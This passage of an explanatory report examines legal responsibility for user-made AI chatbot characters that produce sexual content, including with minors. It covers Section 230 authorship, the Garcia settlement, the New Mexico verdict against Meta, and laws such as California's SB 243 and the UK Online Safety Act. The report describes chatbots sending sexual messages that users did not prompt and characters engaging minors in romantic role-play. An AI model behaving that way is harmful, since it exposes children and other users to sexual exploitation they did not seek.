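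Some popular measures would be misleading here. Platforms often publish the share of removed content that their own software found before anyone reported it. Facebook (2021) said this share had risen from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech, but warned that it doesn't show what the company misses. For sexual characters, the share would be high almost automatically. If users never report them, a platform that finds ten and misses 10,000 scores 100%.

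Counts of reports to the authorities have a similar weakness, because a higher number can mean more abuse or better detection. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Meta sent more than 2.6 million from Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the last quarter of 2025. Neither company's total separates out material from user-made characters.

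European law requires more reporting, but mostly about process. According to the cover letter to OpenAI's 2025 report, the Digital Services Act requires providers to describe government orders, user notices, complaints, automated tools and human moderators. This duty may cover only part of a chatbot service. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reports on "certain features" of its site that fall within the law's scope.

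Australia's regulator, eSafety, has obtained the most relevant information so far, because it chose the questions and can seek penalties if a company doesn't answer. Its *Responses to transparency notices* describes these powers. But when eSafety asked companies how accurate their safety tools were, Chub had no error rates, Nomi no longer recorded them for some tools, and Chai described its own as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it did "prevalence testing", which is the right kind of measurement, but the published summary doesn't give the results. eSafety did not verify the companies' answers.

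Even figures that companies publish routinely need to be verified. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) audited the counts in social media transparency reports and found that only four platforms passed. Facebook and Instagram failed because Meta's figures for the same quarter changed from one release to the next, across seven successive pairs of quarters.

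## Who is legally responsible for a user-made character

Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible for its characters, but they may first have to decide who wrote what the characters say. A user writes Bruno the baker's persona, the company's model writes his replies, and the stranger chatting with him writes much of the text the model continues. Laws about online speech mostly assume that a user wrote the material and a company only stored it.

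### Section 230 and the question of authorship

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but generally not Meta. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or material the company created itself. Under the statute, anyone responsible for material even "in part" counts as a creator, so one piece of text can have several creators.

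Some courts apply a three-part test, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) sets out. A company is immune if it provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information. Meta would easily meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the plaintiff accuses it of. The third is difficult to apply to user-made characters because who provided the information depends on which part of the character is in dispute.

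| Part of the character | Who produced it | Platform's case for immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions the maker typed | The maker | Strong |
| Name, tagline or picture drafted by the platform's software | The software, from the maker's description | Uncertain |
| A place on a "popular" list | The platform, using figures on use | Uncertain |
| A reply in a chat | The base model, from text by the platform, maker and user | Weak |

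The best argument for protecting replies is that the model only transforms what people give it. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Google was immune when it turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. A lawyer for a character platform could argue that the model similarly turns a maker's description and a user's messages into dialogue, and that the people who asked for a sexual scene are responsible for it. Another argument is that a platform might stop letting users make characters if it had to defend a lawsuit over any sentence a character produced.

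The opposing argument starts from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which another federal appeals court held that a website loses immunity if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. A character's reply can contain a sexual proposition that appears nowhere in the persona instructions, whereas a map pin adds nothing to the false address it displays. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* that software which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond arranging other people's content and wouldn't be protected, but his remark was not a ruling. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said it doesn't cover generative AI, although courts needn't follow what legislators say decades later.

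The second argument is better for most user-made characters. Bruno's maker wrote about bread, so it would be strange to call him the author of an explicit scene. In Li's study of FlowGPT, some chatbots wrote sexual messages in chats where the user's messages weren't sexual, so it is hard to blame those users either. The platform has a better case if a maker supplies an obscene greeting and the software displays it unchanged. Even then, Meta would have to show which words the maker wrote, because AI Studio's software drafted names, taglines and behaviour for its makers.

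Someone who deliberately builds a character to sexualise a real person or a child may have broken the law, whatever a court decides about the platform. But the maker may be anonymous, abroad or a minor, and can't see other users' conversations with the character. The company is easier to find and has far more control over the character's replies.

### What Garcia v. Character Technologies settled

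The best-known case about a user-made character didn't resolve who is legally responsible for one. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's parent company, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to characters on the service, including one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. She alleged that some of the exchanges were sexual and that the companies had released a dangerously designed product without adequate warnings.

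Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, relying on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. It argued that the characters' replies were speech and that its users had a right to receive them. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway rejected most of the motion. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She also allowed the product-liability claims to continue where they concerned defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it.

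The order decided only whether the case could continue. Garcia still had to prove her allegations, and Conway left open the possibility of viewing the speech question differently with more evidence. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families in January 2026. The settlement ended the case before a trial or an appeal, so the order remains one trial judge's preliminary view. Other judges can find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

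Character.AI's decision not to use Section 230 in its defence is limited evidence that the argument is weak. A company with a strong Section 230 argument would normally raise it early, because it can end a case before the company has to hand over internal documents. OpenAI also did not use it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over a false claim ChatGPT made up about a radio host, and won on other grounds in 2025. The companies' lawyers may have thought the argument would fail, or they may have wanted to avoid a ruling against it that would bind them later.

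The app's design can be hard to distinguish from its ideas. A missing age check is clearly design, and memory and unprompted messages probably are too. But "the character became too affectionate" could describe a fault in training the model or an objection to what it said. Design and ideas are separate in a forum post, but they are harder to separate in a chatbot because its design produces the words.

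### The attorneys general ask Meta six questions

On 27 May 2025, a month after The Wall Street Journal published its tests, the attorneys general (chief law-enforcement lawyers) of 28 US states wrote to Meta's chief legal officer. In the letter, published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), they relied on the newspaper's findings about users registered as minors and about characters that posed as children. They distinguished personas created by Meta from those made by users, but noted that Meta had approved the user-made ones and recommended them as "popular".

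The officials asked whether Meta had removed guardrails to allow romantic or sexual role-play and whether such role-play was still available. They then asked about users under 18 and personas identifying as under 18, and whether Meta planned to end access in either case. Meta had two weeks to answer.

All six questions were about what "Meta AI" could do. None were about the makers or how Meta reviewed their characters before publication. The signatories thus treated a user-made character as a capability of Meta's own system, which is a sensible way to investigate a shared base model but doesn't address who counts as the character's author. They cited no law that Meta might have broken, which a request for information doesn't require, but they did point out that they prosecute sexual crimes against children.

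### Brazil demands that Meta remove characters

Brazil's government treated AI Studio more like a website hosting users' posts. On 18 August 2025 the federal Attorney General's Office sent Meta a notice demanding that it immediately remove characters that looked and spoke like children and simulated sexual conversations. Users had made them in AI Studio, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil* (2025). The office also asked what Meta was doing to protect minors, and objected that no effective filter kept unsuitable material from 13- to 18-year-olds.

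No court had ordered the notice, but the government reminded Meta of a recent Supreme Court ruling under which platforms can be liable if they don't promptly remove illegal content after being notified. A notice makes it harder for Meta to say later that it didn't know about the content.

This works well for a character with an objectionable name, picture or description, because an official can point to it and Meta can delete it. Such a rule is meant for cases like the schoolgirl character that the Journal reported in February 2025 and found still available two months later. It works badly for replies, because an official can't request the removal of a reply before the model writes it, and a similar character on the same model may produce the same reply the next day. The demand for an explanation of Meta's safeguards was therefore the more useful half of the notice.

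### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. They included Meta, Instagram, Character Technologies, OpenAI and xAI. The agency asked, among other things, how the companies develop and approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement.

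The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to respond, so the inquiry can reveal more than press tests. A reporter can show that a character produced a sexual reply, but the agency can ask how many characters the company rejected and what its own tests found. Those answers are much less useful to parents and researchers if they stay confidential.

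The agency can also act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In a deception case, it wouldn't have to establish who wrote a character's replies, because the case would be about the company's own statements about safety. New Mexico took the same approach under state law.

### What the New Mexico jury decided

New Mexico sued Meta before AI Studio opened. Its claims concerned Facebook and Instagram as a whole. They addressed Meta's statements about safety, as well as features that kept children on the apps or helped adults find children there. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) explains that the state chose not to sue Meta as a publisher of users' content in order to avoid Section 230.

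The jury trial on the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act ran from 2 February to 24 March 2026. Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, told jurors that the company had repeatedly warned that harmful material gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he said (Poritz, 2026, *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*).

The jury disagreed. To count violations, it had to decide how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or wouldn't have used it if they had been. It arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had about 195,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico in March 2024.

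Jurors saw evidence about chatbots in February, when Damon McCoy presented the red-teaming results. But the 75,000 violations are a count of young people, not conversations, and the total isn't broken down by risk, so a juror could have reached it by considering only adults who message children on Instagram. The verdict shows that the jury believed Meta had misled young users about the platform, but not that it found any user-made character unlawful.

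### The judge's ruling on public nuisance

Judge Bryan Biedscheid held a second trial in May, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. This is an old legal claim against activities that harm a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes the air. On 6 August he ruled that Meta had created one. He compared the platforms to the factory, posts and advertising to its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation to the pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for treatment, which brought the total to $942 million.

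His findings include a short paragraph on chatbots, which relies on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation. On 7 May, Levine testified about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions and why this is dangerous for minors. The jury had given its verdict six weeks earlier, so his testimony can't have influenced it. The paragraph doesn't distinguish Meta AI from characters written by Meta or its users.

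Biedscheid rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the state was challenging the design of the platforms rather than third-party content. He relied partly on *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged reckless driving. A company can be responsible for building such a filter even though users take the pictures. In ruling on immunity, he didn't address who writes a chatbot's reply, and he didn't need to for this claim.

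Still, lawyers could use the same reasoning to challenge a character platform's decisions to recommend seductive characters, let them send unsolicited pictures or make them available to suspected minors. A court might then hold the company responsible without deciding whether the maker or Meta is the author of Bruno's words. Plaintiffs usually avoid hard legal questions when they can, which probably explains more of the recent litigation than any agreement about authorship.

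The order also includes what New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, called "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). The order protects only minors in that state and sets no date by which Meta must comply, and Meta plans to appeal (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

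The immediate effect on user-made characters may be small, since Meta had already closed them to teenagers. A court order would make it harder for the company to reverse that decision, and it matters more for Meta AI, which teenagers can still use. The order would also have to work without a strict age check, since the New Mexico Department of Justice notes that Biedscheid did not require hard age verification and left that choice to the state's legislature.

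### Does the August 2026 agreement cover AI characters?

On 26 August, Meta announced a much larger settlement with 51 attorneys general by California's count, or 52 by some other accounts. Meta would pay up to $18 billion over ten years and change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers. The settlement would resolve a suit over features that allegedly drive compulsive use, eight days after the trial began. The California Attorney General announced it as a proposed settlement that still needed court approval.

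The agreement doesn't appear to contain a specific rule on AI characters. Meta (2026) listed its main points as daily time limits, blocks on night-time use, muted notifications during school hours and new parental controls. Gioino also reported hidden like counts, a ban on certain beauty filters, stronger age verification and five years of checks by an independent auditor. Torrez told her he had hoped a national settlement would match New Mexico's chatbot ban, and she reported that he thought the deal left out this harm.

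He had an interest in the comparison, since it made his own state's result look better. But Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also treated chatbots as a problem still to be addressed. He said on the day of the settlement that they "pose a comparable concern", according to *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026). Colorado's own claims against Meta had been about social media.

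The stronger age checks could still help Meta enforce its ban on teenagers using characters. Shortly before the settlement, Fortune (2026) reported that Torrez was preparing state bills that would extend to AI and chatbots.

### What current rules require

Most of the newer rules avoid the American uncertainty about who is responsible by placing a duty directly on the company that runs the service. The rules differ in what the company must prevent, and several are clearer about pictures than about text, which leaves a gap for products that mainly produce text.

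| Law or code | Who has the duty | Sexual material it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | The service provider | Illegal text and images; the age-check rule for pornography excludes text alone |
| California's SB 243 | The operator of a companion chatbot | For known minors, explicit images and text directly urging explicit conduct |
| Australia's age-restricted material codes | The service provider | Sexually explicit text and images, for minors |
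| EU Digital Services Act | The hosting service or platform | Illegal content in any form, plus a general duty to protect minors |
| EU AI Act | Mainly the AI system's provider | No general rule on lawful erotica |
| US Take It Down Act | Anyone who publishes the image, and the platform hosting it | Intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones |

**The United Kingdom.** Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, said in an open letter in November 2024 that if people can create chatbots on a service and make them available to others, it regulates that service in the same way as a social network. It treats what those chatbots produce as user-generated content. In Britain, this means the platform must assess risks, remove illegal material and protect children, whereas in an American court the same classification could make the platform immune from liability.

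The Act requires services to keep pornography from children, but its definition for this duty excludes material that is only text. An explicit picture from a character is covered, but an explicit story may not be, although other duties to protect children could still apply. Ofcom's reading of the Act also depends on users sharing something with one another, so it may not cover a chatbot that only its creator can use and whose output cannot be shared. In February 2026 the British government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. This would bring private characters under those duties but would not cover lawful erotic text.

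California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to the operator that makes the chatbot available, so the person who wrote Bruno has no duties under it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. For these users, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

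That wording would allow a character to court a 13-year-old for weeks without sending a picture or directly urging any act. The leaked Meta standards contained a similar gap. The law does let people harmed by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Its main weakness is the word "knows", because a minor who successfully claimed to be 25 may get no protection.

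Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit interactions. Newsom objected that it might amount to a total ban on minors using such tools. That month he also signed AB 316, which prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open whether a character's maker or the platform is responsible, but neither can use that defense.

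The industry codes that Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, registered in September 2025 come closest to addressing the problem that the reporters found. Since March 2026, they have required companion chatbot services to keep sexually explicit material, including explicit conversation, from children and to check ages where the risk warrants it. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes don't generally forbid an adult from having a sexual conversation with an adult character.

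**The European Union.** Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores material for users is generally not liable for illegal content until it knows about it, and must then act quickly. This rule fits a character description written by a user, but it is much less clear that a company is only storing a reply its own model has just written. Platforms open to minors must also ensure a high level of safety for them, and the largest platforms must assess and reduce wider risks.

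The AI Act regulates the AI system itself. It requires providers to ensure people know they are talking to an AI, which would affect a character that insists it is real. It also prohibits systems that exploit someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A character that manipulated a lonely teenager might fall under this ban, but one that was merely affectionate would not. The Act poses little legal risk to ordinary makers, because its duties don't apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

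The Take It Down Act, a US federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms that carry users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act covers AI-made pictures like those Reuters obtained from celebrity characters, at least once someone publishes them. It doesn't cover sexual text in a celebrity's name, and a picture a character sends to one user in a private chat may not count as published.

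Two senators introduced a broader bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. The original version would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors, require age verification and make it a crime to knowingly provide chatbots that solicit minors for sexual conduct. Gioino reported in August that the Kids Online Safety Act and a bill on age checks in app stores had left committee in March 2026 and then stalled. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and lawmakers will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

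### The objection on behalf of adult fiction

Adults can lawfully write, buy and read sexual fiction, including fiction about cruel people and terrible relationships. A user who writes a love story with a character is doing something similar, and critics of broad restrictions see no good reason for the law to treat it worse because software wrote part of it. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games deserve the same protection as books and films, even though players help shape the story. A company worried about penalties will tend to remove lawful material along with the unlawful, because it risks more by leaving up an unlawful character than by deleting a lawful one.

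Age checks burden adults even if the rule concerns only children. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Gioino that Meta's August agreement would subject all users to "invasive age assurance".

The First Amendment limits governments, so nobody has a right to make Meta produce erotica, and Meta may ban romance from its own service just as a publisher may reject a novel. This is a reply only to complaints about company policy, not to objections to a statute. Official pressure can also lead a company to adopt a "voluntary" policy that lawmakers couldn't have imposed directly.

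Laws that protect minors are better defended on the ground that adults keep access to the material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority considered the burden on adults incidental to the state's legitimate aim of protecting children. The ruling helps lawmakers who want an age check before explicit role-play, but it is less helpful for regulating a general assistant or a catalogue of mostly non-sexual characters, where sexual material may be a small share of what people use.

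Some defenders of regulation go further and argue that a model's output isn't speech, since a model has no opinions to express. Conway's order in the Garcia case lends some support to this view. But the user has views and imagination, and writes part of the story. Readers also have rights. It would be odd if a novelist's sexual scene lost all protection because she drafted it with an AI character instead of alone.

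The objection is therefore strong against a law that bans explicit conversations between adults and adult characters, but weak against one that keeps children out of such conversations. Sexual fiction about child characters is harder for the law to restrict than for a platform. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on certain images that appeared to show minors but involved no real child, while leaving obscenity law in place. A legislature trying to ban sexual text about invented children would have to work within those limits, whereas Meta can refuse to generate it immediately.
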